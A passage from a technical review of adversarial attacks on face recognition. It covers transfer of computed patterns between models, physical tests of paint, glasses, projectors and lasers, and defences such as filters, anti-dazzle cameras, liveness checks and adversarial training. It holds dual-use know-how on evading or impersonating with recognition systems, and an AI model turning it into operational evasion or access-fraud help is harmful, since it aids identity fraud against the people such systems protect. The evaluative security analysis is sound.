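where θ is the angle between the two lists. If the models are equally sensitive overall and cos θ is 0.1, a pattern that lowers similarity by 0.6 on the surrogate lowers it by only 0.06 on the target. Worn patterns make large changes, so the formula is only a guide. Still, it shows that transfer depends on how fragile the target is in general, as well as on how closely it resembles the surrogate.

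Researchers disagree somewhat about which similarities between systems help an attack transfer. *FACESEC* studied five systems and found that a black-box attacker gains significantly more from knowing the target's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) than from knowing its training data.

*Adversarial Camouflage* allows a rough check of how training data and architecture each affect transfer. It tested patterns computed on IR50, a convolutional network, which builds up a description of a face from small neighbouring areas. One target model had the same architecture as IR50 but was trained on synthetic faces. Another, TransFace, was trained on the same photographs as IR50 but is a transformer, a design that can compare distant parts of a face directly.

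| Pattern | Accuracy of the model with the same architecture | Accuracy of the model with the same training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns, average | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Chevrons computed on IR50 | 68.3% | 78.5% |
| Stripes computed on IR50 | 74.4% | 95.8% |

This check only partly supports *FACESEC*. Accuracy fell further on the model with the same architecture, but random patterns also hurt that model more. Relative to accuracy with random patterns, the chevrons lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points on both models, while the stripes lowered it by 15 points on the model with the same architecture and 4 on the other.

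### Why transfer fails

A program that computes a pattern uses anything that lowers the surrogate's score, including quirks of that model's training. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) showed this overfitting with glasses-shaped patterns computed on ArcFace. As the program was allowed to change each pixel more, success on two other models first rose and then fell, peaking at a limit of about 40 brightness levels out of 255. Above that limit, the extra freedom mostly helped the program exploit ArcFace.

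Transfer also depended on the starting picture. The pattern produced a successful impersonation on CosFace, another open model, in 36.8% of cases when the computation began with the attacker's own face and in 49.8% when it began with the target's. Both versions fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, every time, so the surrogate results did not reveal this difference.

### Several surrogates at once

One remedy is to compute the pattern on several models together, known as an ensemble. For dodging, the objective becomes

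$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S\big(f_k(x_{t,p}),\,y_k\big)\big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the *k*th of *K* surrogates, $y_k$ is the wearer's stored embedding on that model, and $w_k$ is the model's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. Each model compares its own embeddings, and the program combines only the scores. The smoothness and printability terms can stay unchanged. For impersonation, $y_k$ is the target's embedding and the sum has a minus sign.

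Suppose one pattern lowers similarity to 0.05 on model A and 0.45 on model B, while another lowers it to 0.22 on A and 0.24 on B. A program that used only model A would choose the first pattern, but one that used an equally weighted ensemble of both models would choose the second, which has a lower average (0.23 versus 0.25) and does well on both.

More surrogates bring diminishing returns. Imagine that a share *s* of each model's squared pixel sensitivity is common to all face models and the rest is private to that model. The match between the average of *K* surrogates and an unseen target is then

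$$\cos\theta_K=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+(1-s)/K}}$$

If *s* is 0.1, one surrogate gives 0.10, four give about 0.18, and no number of surrogates can give more than 0.32. Averaging cancels the parts private to each surrogate but doesn't increase the part they share with the target. Real models don't separate so neatly into shared and private parts. Surrogates from one family also share quirks that an unrelated target lacks, so an attack built on four similar networks may transfer little better than one built on a single network.

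AdvMask's program uses an ensemble of models, while *Adversarial Camouflage* uses a method that takes less computation. Its program computed patterns on one model at a time, using ten random starting points for each of four models. The researchers then kept the patterns that did the most harm across all four.

### Random changes, momentum and face-like patterns

Xiao and colleagues compared three further techniques. In the simplest, momentum, each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones:

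$$m_{n+1}=\mu\,m_n+\frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|_1},\qquad p_{n+1}=p_n-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1})$$

In this version, which lowers a similarity score, $g_n$ is the sensitivity at round *n*, μ sets how much of the earlier direction remains, and α is the step size. Changes to a pixel build up if their direction stays the same from round to round and cancel if it keeps reversing. This helps the program avoid patterns that work only because of small irregularities in the surrogate.

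Another technique randomly changes the picture in each round and smooths the sensitivities across neighbouring pixels, to stop the pattern from depending on how one network reacts to exact pixel positions. It closely resembles expectation over transformation, which is used to keep a printed pattern working despite movement.

The largest gains in transfer came from restricting what the pattern could look like. Xiao and colleagues filled the glasses-shaped area with images from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic faces. Their program could change only the numbers that control the generated image, not individual pixels. The resulting pattern looks like somebody's eyes and eyebrows blended into the wearer's face.

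To check that the face-like appearance mattered, they repeated the impersonation test with different versions of the drawing network:

| What the network had learned to draw | Success on ArcFace, the surrogate | Success on CosFace | Success on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random settings) | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

The car network's patterns could fool ArcFace almost as well as the face network's, but they rarely fooled other face models. This is good evidence for the learned-features explanation, because different face models respond similarly to an eyebrow, but there is no reason to expect them to respond similarly to a piece of a car.

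Limiting the number of adjustable quantities seems to help other designs transfer too. AT3D, the printed mesh described earlier, adjusts the coefficients of a three-dimensional face model, and *Adversarial Camouflage* credits this with improving its transfer. The patterns in *Adversarial Camouflage* vary only in colour, width and angle. Some of these patterns lowered accuracy as much on unfamiliar models as on the surrogates used to compute them. In a computer test, chevrons computed on FaceNet lowered TransFace's accuracy to 36.4%, compared with 46.6% for chevrons computed on TransFace itself.

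Combining the techniques doesn't always help. When Xiao and colleagues combined face-like patterns with random input changes, the success rate of dodging attacks on CosFace fell from 61.0% to 50.5%.

### Why the threshold has to be comparable

If a pattern lowers a wearer's similarity to their own record to 0.35, the wearer dodges a system with a threshold of 0.40 but not one with a threshold of 0.28. An impersonator whose pattern raises their similarity to someone else's record to 0.35 succeeds at 0.28 but fails at 0.40. Two papers could therefore report opposite results for the same pattern, even with identical scores, because their systems use different thresholds.

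You can't tell from the thresholds alone which system is stricter, because the spread of scores differs between models. If strangers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both systems, a threshold of 0.28 would match about one pair of strangers in 390 by mistake, compared with one in 32,000 at 0.40. The second system would be far stricter, making it easier to dodge and harder to enter as somebody else. But if the second model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.143, both systems have the same false-match rate, and the different outcomes would reflect a real difference in how the models respond to the pattern.

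Attack success rates can be compared only at the same false-match rate, and studies rarely use the same one. Nguyen and colleagues allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Zolfi and colleagues allowed one in 100 in their corridor test of masks. Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model the highest accuracy on 6,000 pairs of photographs, which balances false matches against missed matches without holding either to a set rate. Jiang and colleagues used thresholds from 0.21 to 0.43, depending on the model.

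### Results in the computer

Xiao and colleagues tested their patterns on two open models and two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business). They edited the glasses-shaped patterns into photographs and used 400 pairs of pictures for each goal. The table shows success rates for patterns computed on ArcFace, using high-quality portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection.

| Goal and method | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
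|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dodging** | | | | |
| Momentum | 18.0% | 64.8% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Momentum and random changes | 29.8% | 70.5% | 16.3% | 73.5% |
| Face-like pattern | 61.0% | 93.8% | 79.8% | 99.0% |
| **Impersonation** | | | | |
| Target's own eye area pasted on | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Momentum | 31.0% | 23.3% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Momentum and random changes | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
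| Face-like pattern | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

Every computed pattern in the table succeeded on ArcFace itself in at least 98.8% of cases. The drop to 17% on Aliyun is typical of how far impersonation success rates can fall when the model changes.

The row for pasted eyes provides a useful baseline. Cutting out the target's eye area and pasting it onto the attacker's picture requires no model, yet it worked better on every unfamiliar system than patterns computed with momentum and random changes. Only the face-like pattern clearly beat it, and with FaceNet as the surrogate, even that pattern achieved impersonation on ArcFace in only 27.5% of cases, compared with 47.3% for pasting. Without this comparison, a reported transfer rate may reflect little more than the effect of covering the attacker's eyes with something that resembles the target's. The dodging rows have no such baseline,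 for example an ordinary pair of glasses.

### Why impersonation usually transfers worse

A pattern designed for one model often has unintended effects on another. These effects can still help the wearer dodge recognition, because almost any large shift away from their own record is enough, but they are unlikely to bring an impersonator closer to one particular record. In a 512-dimensional space, two random directions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude.

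Dodging succeeds more often than impersonation even before an attack is transferred to another system. Cohen and Sharif (2023) attacked near-infrared recognition with a wearable accessory and report success rates of 96.66% for dodging and 36.66% for impersonation against a model with a defence.

The threshold accounts for some of the gap between dodging and impersonation. On Aliyun, the face-like pattern almost always dodged and seldom impersonated, which is what a strict threshold would produce. On CosFace, the two rates were nearly equal, at 61% for dodging and 58% for impersonation. When patterns computed on CosFace were tested on ArcFace, impersonation succeeded more often than dodging, at 66% versus 54%. A lenient threshold on ArcFace would explain both this result and the high success of pasted eyes on the same model. Dodging therefore usually transfers better, but impersonation can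 be easier on a lenient system.

### Painted faces on ten models

*Adversarial Camouflage* provides the broadest physical test. The researchers painted stripes or chevrons on the faces of twenty people and took 1,120 photographs in all, from two distances and in five poses. The table shows how often the ten models failed to match pictures of the same person.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Chevrons computed on TransFace | Stripes computed on IR50 |
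|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 51.3% | 37.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 1.4% | 10.0% | 44.7% | 37.9% |
| SFace (synthetic faces) | 1.1% | 9.8% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| IDiff-Face (synthetic faces) | 1.4% | 9.3% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| IR50 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
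| EdgeFace (transformer) | 0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| IR100 | 0% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| IR18 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The chevrons were designed using TransFace as the surrogate but affected FaceNet about five times as much, so the target's general fragility mattered more than its resemblance to the surrogate. Both FaceNet versions were also among the models most affected by random patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that transformers resist better than convolutional networks. But IR18 and IR100 are also convolutional, and the chevrons affected them slightly less than any of the transformers. These two models and all three transformers in the table were trained on real photographs, so training data may explain part of the transformers' apparent advantage.

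The averages were 19.8% for the chevrons and 5.1% for the random pattern. When an image generator added the same chevrons to pictures of faces, the models missed 74% of matches. Paint on real skin moved the scores towards the threshold, but often not past it. The test was also hard for the attacker because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, each person's pictures all came from one day, and the researchers set the thresholds using that day's unpainted photographs.

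The researchers chose the chevrons based on their results against all ten models in simulated pictures, so none of the models was completely unseen. Someone choosing without those results might do worse.

Several participants said that Face ID, the iPhone's face unlock, refused them while they wore computed patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests that a phone's threshold is probably very strict, and that the paint should work better in searches of huge databases for a similar reason. The phone reports are anecdotal, with no count of attempts and no unlocking test with random paint. The database prediction is plausible where a search uses a strict threshold, but the paint would help less against an officer who reads down a ranked list.

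### Other physical tests

Only a few physical studies give results for a model or product on which the pattern was not prepared:

| Attack | Prepared on | Tested on | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural make-up | FaceNet | ArcFace | Dodging | 98.8% of frames (66.3% with random make-up) |
| Painted chevrons | TransFace | Nine other open models | Dodging | 2.8–51.3% of comparisons (1–10% with random paint) |
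| Printed glasses from Xiao and colleagues | ArcFace | CosFace and FaceNet | Impersonation | Similarity of 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Projected light from Nguyen and colleagues | FaceNet | Unnamed commercial software | Impersonation | 15 of 25 people |
| Projected light from Nguyen and colleagues | FaceNet | Unnamed commercial software | Dodging | 7 of 10 people |
| Pattern on a phone screen | Models other than the camera's | A commercial camera | Dodging | 48–56% of attempts |

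Guetta and colleagues report the highest result, for make-up, but they counted individual frames, and their system often missed faces without make-up too. Nguyen and colleagues counted whole attempts, so the two results can't be ranked against each other.

Xiao and colleagues tested the face-like glasses physically on only one volunteer, who wore pairs made for three targets, and averaged the similarity over 100 video frames for each. On CosFace, the face-like glasses scored between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than glasses from their best earlier method for all three targets. On FaceNet, they made a large difference for one target and almost none for the other two. Xiao and colleagues give no success rate, and the highest FaceNet score, 0.33, would fall short of the 0.43 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for that model. This comparison is approximate because versions of FaceNet differ, but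 it suggests that the improvement in digital transfer had not yet led to reliable impersonation in front of a camera.

Impersonation with the projector worked for 23 of 25 people on FaceNet and 15 of 25 on the commercial software. With so few people, the true rate on the commercial software could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%. In one successful example, the light seems to have disrupted the software's face detection, but the software still returned the target's identity. The projected pattern may therefore sometimes work on an unfamiliar system for reasons unrelated to the embedding the attacker calculated.

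Jiang and colleagues also tested their projected patterns on three Chinese services, Face++, Baidu and Tencent, and report high similarity scores. However, an average score doesn't show how many attempts passed the threshold. If a service required 80 out of 100, an average of 70 could mean that every attempt failed or that half succeeded. Their results on open models are encouraging for the attacker, because moving the attack from the computer to the camera lowered the score less on unfamiliar models than on the surrogate.

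It is harder to judge how well two prominent light-based attacks transfer. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that grey-box and black-box tests on commercial models confirmed that the laser glasses were effective, but the abstract gives no rates. Liu and colleagues say in theirs that digital and physical tests validated ProjAttacker, but that abstract gives no rate for unfamiliar models.

### Phones and access-control systems

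Face-comparison services, such as those from Tencent, Face++ and Amazon, take two pictures and return a score. A phone or door-entry system also controls the camera and may check that the face belongs to a living person. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, 2023) tested printed AT3D meshes on two phones, two access-control systems and commercial services that detect spoofs. In one demonstration, a person wearing a mesh unlocked somebody else's phone despite its anti-spoofing check.

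This is stronger evidence of a practical threat than a score from a comparison service, because the mesh had to get through the whole process from the lens to the decision. But a demonstration shows only that an attack can work, not how often. The meshes were also designed for impersonation at close range, so the result is little evidence about dodging a camera above a street.

Few wearable designs have been tested on commercial recognition systems. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* compares AT3D with seven earlier attacks and lists only two of them, the printed glasses and the RHDE stickers, as tested on such systems. The other five include the hat sticker and AdvMask.

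### Attacks that query the target

Some black-box attacks tune a pattern directly against the target system instead of relying on transfer. The attacker submits a picture, reads the score, changes the pattern slightly and tries again, keeping the changes that help. With enough attempts, the attacker can adapt the pattern to a model without knowing how it works inside. A high success rate shows that the target's scores were useful feedback, but not that the pattern would work on a system it wasn't tuned against.

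The best-known commercial result for printed glasses seems to come from a query-based attack. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair of Glasses* (2016) reports that the glasses impersonated someone in 100% of tests on Face++, and Xiao and colleagues class the black-box part of that research as query-based. The article adds that the researchers edited the glasses onto a picture, so nobody wore them in front of a camera. The 2021 transfer tests did not use Face++'s responses to adjust the pattern, and impersonation on Face++ succeeded in at most 35% of cases with the high-quality portraits. The service may have changed in five years, but the lack of feedback probably explains much of the difference.

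The same caution applies to other figures. The infrared-absorbing ink attack used the target model's confidence scores, so its 82% average measures how well a pattern works after tuning on each model. RHDE also needs the model's outputs, because it moves its stickers until recognition fails. Duan and colleagues needed an average of 834 queries to fool an object classifier with a simulated laser line.

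An attacker can easily make hundreds of attempts with image files and a service that returns scores. This is much harder in front of a real camera, where each attempt takes time, as it did with the untuned laser glasses, and may be recorded. A gate gives a little feedback by opening or staying shut, but a street camera doesn't show a passer-by whether it found a match, let alone how close the score was.

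An attacker who can obtain a copy of the product could adjust a pattern privately and then use it once on the real system. The result would depend on whether the two installations have the same software version, threshold and lighting.

### What is known about surveillance products

None of these studies tested a computed pattern on a live police watchlist system. The phone-screen test by Leonenkova and colleagues came closest because it used a commercial camera.

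Results from comparison services are a poor substitute for tests on surveillance systems. Surveillance systems usually work with poorer pictures, which makes dodging easier, but they also have many more pictures, which makes it harder. An attack that dodges Aliyun in 99% of edited portraits could therefore do better or worse against a street camera, and the published tests aren't enough to tell which.

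The same chevrons caused FaceNet to miss about half of the matches and IR18 fewer than 3%, so it is risky to guess from open models how well an attack will work on a system whose model is unknown. The model's age is a clue, because Google published FaceNet in 2015 and many newer models in the test were harder to fool, but operators seldom announce which version they run.

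## Defences in the camera and in the software

A defence at a gate can keep the gate shut whenever a check fails, but a defence for a street camera has to recover the face, or the person goes unidentified. Many defences therefore work much better against impersonation than against dodging.

### Filters and exposure

The simplest defence is the infrared-cut filter, which weakens attacks such as the lamps on a cap or the 785-nanometre laser in the glasses. The filter also prevents infrared night vision, so a security camera that moves it aside after dark loses the protection. An attacker can also use visible light, as the Kansas group did with its 685-nanometre laser.

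A filter is less useful against a laser aimed straight into the lens. If the filter lets through 1% of the infrared, a faint pattern on someone's cheek would nearly vanish. But an infrared version of the 5 mW pointer in the earlier example would still deliver about 56 microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²) after the filter, and a few µW/cm² is enough to dazzle many cameras.

A fixed filter can't stop a laser whose colour nobody knows in advance. Laser light covers a very narrow range of wavelengths, so safety goggles for a laboratory with a green laser only have to remove a narrow band of green. But people can buy lasers at nearly any visible wavelength, as Ritt points out, and a filter for green light lets a red beam through. Adding a filter for every possible colour would eventually block the scene too, because light from the scene has the same wavelengths. The infrared-cut filter avoids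 this problem only because a daylight camera doesn't need infrared.

A shorter exposure limits dazzle, but a longer one removes the stripes caused by a flickering room lamp, so the two defences conflict. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once avoids the stripes without a longer exposure, but it does not protect against a steady beam. High-dynamic-range photography preserves more detail in bright scenes, but *Lights, Camera, Attack* exploits this process.

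### Cameras that remove laser light

The Fraunhofer IOSB, a German optics institute, has built cameras that cope with lasers of different colours. Ritt and Eberle (2015), in *Automatic Laser Glare Suppression in Electro-Optical Sensors*, describe one that uses an array of 1,024 by 768 tiny mirrors. It works in four steps:

1. A grating spreads the light from each point of the scene into a small spectrum, so that different colours land on different mirrors.
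2. A second sensor watches the mirrors for the intense stray light that a laser produces.
3. The mirrors that the laser hits tilt and send its light away from the camera's sensor.
4. Another grating recombines the remaining colours into a picture.

The camera therefore loses only a band of colour near the laser's wavelength and keeps the rest of the light from the same spot. In a field trial, a red 2.7 mW laser 73 m away dazzled a large part of the central picture. With the mirrors active, the person operating the laser became visible, though the colours were distorted.

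On average, the mirrors reduced laser light by 45.5 decibels, a factor of about 35,000. The whole system let through only 26% of ordinary light, so it needs nearly four times the exposure. After dark, that could lengthen an exposure from 1/50 of a second to about 1/13. The walking person's face in the earlier example, only 50 pixels wide, would then blur across about 35 pixels instead of nine.

Fraunhofer's second design splits the light into blue, green and red and sends each to its own sensor. A laser has one colour, so it blinds one sensor and leaves the other two usable. Some ordinary colour cameras have three sensors, but too much laser light leaks between them. *Preventing image information loss of imaging sensors in case of laser dazzle* (2019) reports a separation between sensors of 30 to 40 decibels in a commercial camera over most of the visible range, and over 60 decibels in the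 Fraunhofer design.

Software then averages the three pictures, leaving out any pixel value above 250 out of 255. If a point reads 90 in blue, 110 in green and 255 in red, a plain average gives 152 and the filtered average gives 100. When all three sensors saturate at the same point, the software keeps the values, on the assumption that the sun or another broad source is the cause.

The following table applies these measurements to the 5 mW pointer at 15 m. The last column is a calculation, not a test result.

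| Camera | Reduction in laser light | Equivalent irradiance at the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | None | 5,600 µW/cm² |
| Commercial three-sensor camera | 1,000 to 10,000 times in the other two colours | 0.6–5.6 µW/cm² |
| Micromirror camera | About 35,000 times | 0.16 µW/cm² |
| Fraunhofer three-colour camera | Over 1,000,000 times in the other two colours | Under 0.006 µW/cm² |

On Ritt's two unprotected cameras, 0.05 µW/cm² of laser light blinded 2% of the picture's width, so both Fraunhofer designs look very strong by comparison. But *Preventing image information loss* reports that the micromirrors worked well mainly at lower dazzle levels. When the laser dazzled nearly the whole view, the camera had to remove so much light that contrast and colour were badly degraded.

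Outdoors, the three-colour camera kept a hut on a meadow visible while a laser nearly filled one sensor's picture. But with a green laser, the filtering worked on only about half the image, because many dazzled pixels were just below the cut-off of 250. The demonstration camera's view was less than 9° wide, and its combined picture was black and white. Ritt and Eberle (2020), in *Use of complementary wavelength bands for laser dazzle protection*, describe a later two-sensor version that keeps colour.

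The three-colour camera fails completely only if each sensor receives a laser of its own colour, so three attackers with different-coloured pointers might defeat it, though one pointer can't. They would all have to keep their beams on the same lens, which is difficult even for one person. Neither field trial ran face-recognition software, so the benefit to recognition is still only inferred from the pictures.

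### Cameras that spread laser light

Another defence is to put a patterned piece of glass or plastic, called a phase mask, in front of the lens. The mask spreads the laser's light over many pixels instead of letting it focus to a point. It also blurs the rest of the picture, so a neural network has to sharpen the image afterwards.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems*, tested a mask that cut the peak laser light on the sensor by a factor of 5.6 at 18 m and 30 at 76 m. Restored pictures were almost as close to the originals with the laser on (0.740) as with it off (0.746), on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. But this score is an average over the whole picture, which can hide a serious local loss. The pixels under the laser spot still saturated, so the network had no data from which to restore a face there.

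Some networks fill saturated areas of an image with a plausible guess. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024) describes one that fills in these areas before removing the blur. That may help a drone stay on course, but it is risky for identifying people. The network might generate a realistic eye that doesn't match the person's real one, and the recognition model would compare it with the watchlist as if the camera had recorded it.

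Two papers from 2025 claim much greater protection. In *Learning to See Through Flare*, Peng, Gemar and colleagues trained a mask and a restoration network together on 100,000 images. They say the system can handle peak laser light up to a million times the saturation level, at any visible wavelength, with restored pictures 10.1% better than those from other learned masks. In *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image Reconstruction*, Meyer, Henrichsen and colleagues deliberately defocus the lens and then reconstruct a sharp picture. Their destructive tests suggest that this could let a sensor tolerate about a thousand times more laser light.

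Meyer and colleagues' figure is for permanent damage, which is much easier to prevent than dazzle. Suppose a laser puts a million times the saturation level on one pixel. Spreading the light evenly over 1,000 pixels might save the sensor, but each pixel would still receive 1,000 times the saturation level. Optical limiters, materials that darken under intense light, have a similar weakness. Ritt, Walter and Eberle explain in *Research on Laser Protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB* that limiters react only at light levels far above those that dazzle a camera.

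Speed also matters, because a watchlist camera has to process live video. Dippon, Limbach and colleagues, also at Fraunhofer, describe an embedded system that records and reconstructs pictures in near real time.

### A second camera

For most sites, a second ordinary camera is probably more practical than special optics, because it gives the system another chance when a beam or pattern defeats the first. In the make-up study, almost every wearer whom the system recognised was matched by only one of the two cameras.

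If a match on either camera raises an alert, two cameras produce roughly twice as many false alerts as one at the same threshold. A second camera also does little against a plain mask or dark glasses, which hide the same features from both cameras.

### Alarms and rejected frames

Software can reject a frame if too many pixels are saturated, or raise an alarm if the picture changes suddenly. These checks work well against crude blinding but can miss most striped frames, as the driving-video tests showed.

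Rejecting the frame is often enough at a gate. On a street, the operator learns only that somebody interfered with the camera, and frequent false alarms would make that warning less useful. If 10,000 people pass a camera in a day, one of them attacks it, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff would get about 100 false alarms and at most one real one.

### How liveness detection works

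Liveness detection checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. Texture checks look for traces of printing, a screen's pixel grid or the flat shine of paper. Infrared checks compare how skin and other materials reflect infrared light. Many screens appear dark in infrared images, but laser-printed photographs can pass the check, as the Idiap tests showed.

Depth checks test whether the face has a three-dimensional shape. With two cameras a distance *B* apart, a point at distance *Z* appears shifted between the pictures by

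$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and the cameras are 5 cm apart. A nose 48 cm away shifts by about 104 pixels and an ear 58 cm away by about 86. A flat photograph held upright at 50 cm shifts by 100 pixels everywhere, which gives it away.

Challenge-response checks require the person to make a movement they can't predict in advance, such as turning left or blinking. Some phones flash colours on the screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order. A still photograph can't respond, but these checks take time, exclude some people with disabilities and can't be used on passers-by who don't know the camera is there.

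All four methods are designed to spot a fake face, but someone wearing printed glasses or computer-designed make-up is alive, has a three-dimensional head and can blink on request. A texture check might detect the pattern, but the other methods would probably let the wearer through. A rigid mask or mesh is easier to detect because it covers skin and moves unnaturally, although one AT3D mesh unlocked a phone despite the phone's liveness check.

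Projected light has the same advantage as make-up. Liu and colleagues say in the ProjAttacker abstract that earlier attacks often fail liveness detection, partly because skin-like masks cover the face, and that a projector avoids this. The abstract gives no pass rate for any liveness check, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the advantage is. A check that flashes its own colours might detect the extra light.

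### Printed photographs under coloured light

Coloured light can also make a fake face look real to the software. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called AdvColor, in which the attacker holds up a printed photograph of someone with access and lights it with a coloured lamp. The system checks for a fake, then checks picture quality, then matches the face.

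The attacker chooses only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue. A program simulates a group of candidate colours on the photograph and moves the group towards those that pass most often. It needs only the system's yes-or-no answer on whether the face is real, plus a quality score from a separate model. To make the colour work in front of a camera, it tests each candidate under 40 random changes in brightness, angle, blur and position.

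The target was CDCN++, a popular open anti-spoofing model. It accepted 7% of the printed photographs as real faces under normal light and 96% in the best arrangement of lamp and camera. Cao and colleagues report a success rate of 88%, which they describe as the overall rate but define as a share of the photographs that had already passed the first two checks. It is unclear which they mean. If the definition is correct, the rate for the whole pipeline was about 84% at most.

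Like related models, CDCN++ learns to estimate depth from a single ordinary picture, which may be why a lamp could mislead it. A system with two cameras or a depth sensor measures depth, so it should still detect that the paper is flat, whatever its colour.

The quality check stopped many attacks that didn't account for it. In a simulation with 50 pictures, the anti-spoofing model accepted every one, but only 29% got through the whole pipeline when the attacker's program ignored the quality score. When the program also tried to keep that score high, 94% got through, so a defence can look effective if it is tested only against attacks that ignore it.

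The search needed about 24,000 queries per picture, which would take nearly seven hours at one attempt a second. But an attacker doesn't have to repeat it for every picture, because Cao and colleagues found three colours that worked on many. With the lamp to one side, the best of these passed the anti-spoofing model 95% of the time. The same colour passed 60% of the time when the camera was to one side instead.

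Two commercial anti-spoofing products did much better, accepting 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs. The researchers couldn't query these products enough to tune the colours, so they used random ones. The paper gives no rate for the same products under normal light, so the colour may not have helped. One product required a wider view, which exposed the edges of the printed photographs, and the other often rejected coloured pictures before the anti-spoofing check began.

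Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry, and half reported that customers had already complained of visible attacks. The respondents were anonymous and came from an online marketplace for small tasks, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing and reporting how well a system detects presentation attacks. Its two main error rates are

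$$\text{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{attacks of that type}},\qquad \text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine people flagged as attacks}}{\text{genuine people}}$$

Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack. If a product accepts 2 of 100 photographs and 20 of 100 masks, its rates are 2% and 20%. An average of 11% would hide its weakness against masks. Testers also need BPCER, which measures how often the product rejects genuine users as attacks, because a product could reject every attack by rejecting everybody.

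Cao and colleagues compare their fooling rate to APCER. If a laboratory treated normal and coloured light as two types of attack, CDCN++ would have an APCER of 7% under normal light and up to 96% under coloured light. A laboratory that tested only normal light would report 7% and miss the problem.

The standard applies to computed patterns worn on the face, because its definition covers anything presented to the camera to interfere with the system, including to hide one's identity. It does not cover changes to an image file. A laser fired into the lens from across a street is a less clear case, because it disturbs the camera without presenting a false face.

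But the standard does not set a pass mark or list the attacks that a laboratory must try. A product can do well against photographs, screens and masks without being tested against patterned glasses. Even a test with such glasses would be weak evidence of resistance unless their maker computed the pattern against that product, because the product may resist an ordinary pair, or one made for another model, far more easily.

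### Finding and removing patterns

After the liveness check, software can search the face for a suspicious patch and remove it. Wang and colleagues write a picture with a patch as

$$x^{adv}=(1-M)\,x+M\,p$$

where *M* is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, *x* is the original picture and *p* is the pattern. A defence estimates the marked area, $\hat M$, and replaces it with new content *r*:

$$x^{clean}=(1-\hat M)\,x^{adv}+\hat M\,r$$

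Some defences estimate which part of the image the patch covers and replace it, which removes all of the attacker's pixels if the estimate is exactly right. *IAP* (2025), a paper on inconspicuous patches, describes two recent defences of this kind, DIFFender and DiffPAD. Both find the patch and repair the picture using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

Removing the pattern doesn't recover the face underneath. With printed glasses, the repair covers much of the area around the eyes, which the network has to generate. This could stop an impersonation but leave the wearer unrecognised. The software may also mistake ordinary glasses, tattoos or bold make-up for an attack.

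Attackers can make the pattern harder to find. *IAP* notes that recent defences look for areas that stand out, and its method places large changes where people are less likely to notice them. Natural make-up may be even harder to separate from the face, because it has no clear edge.

### Training on attacked faces

Developers can also train the model on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. Cao and colleagues did this with coloured light, using an objective that amounts to

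$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\alpha}\ L\big(f_\theta(c_\alpha(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_\alpha(x)$ is the picture *x* under colour α, *y* is the correct answer, *L* is the model's error and θ is the set of numbers in the model that can be adjusted. In each round, the program finds the colour that causes the most errors in a batch of pictures, then adjusts the model to make fewer errors under that colour.

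They compared this with ten existing defences, some of which appear below. The first two columns give the chance that the model rates a random real face as more genuine than a random fake. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the undefended model scored 0.98 on ordinary pictures.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Ordinary and coloured pictures | Coloured pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
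| Denoising inside the network | 0.87 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Randomised smoothing (training with added noise) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Training on the worst colours | 0.86 | 0.79 | 19% |

Training on the worst colours helped most, but it lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 0.98 to 0.86. The model therefore ranked a real and a fake face in the wrong order about 14% of the time, up from 2%. A system using it would turn away more genuine users, accept more fakes, or both.

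The improvement also shrank once the attacker adapted. When Cao and colleagues reran their search on the retrained model, 85% of the simulated attacks passed the anti-spoofing check and the overall success rate was 77%. The search needed over 33,000 queries instead of about 24,000. The 19% in the table is for colours that nobody had tuned against the retrained model, so it greatly understates what a determined attacker could do.

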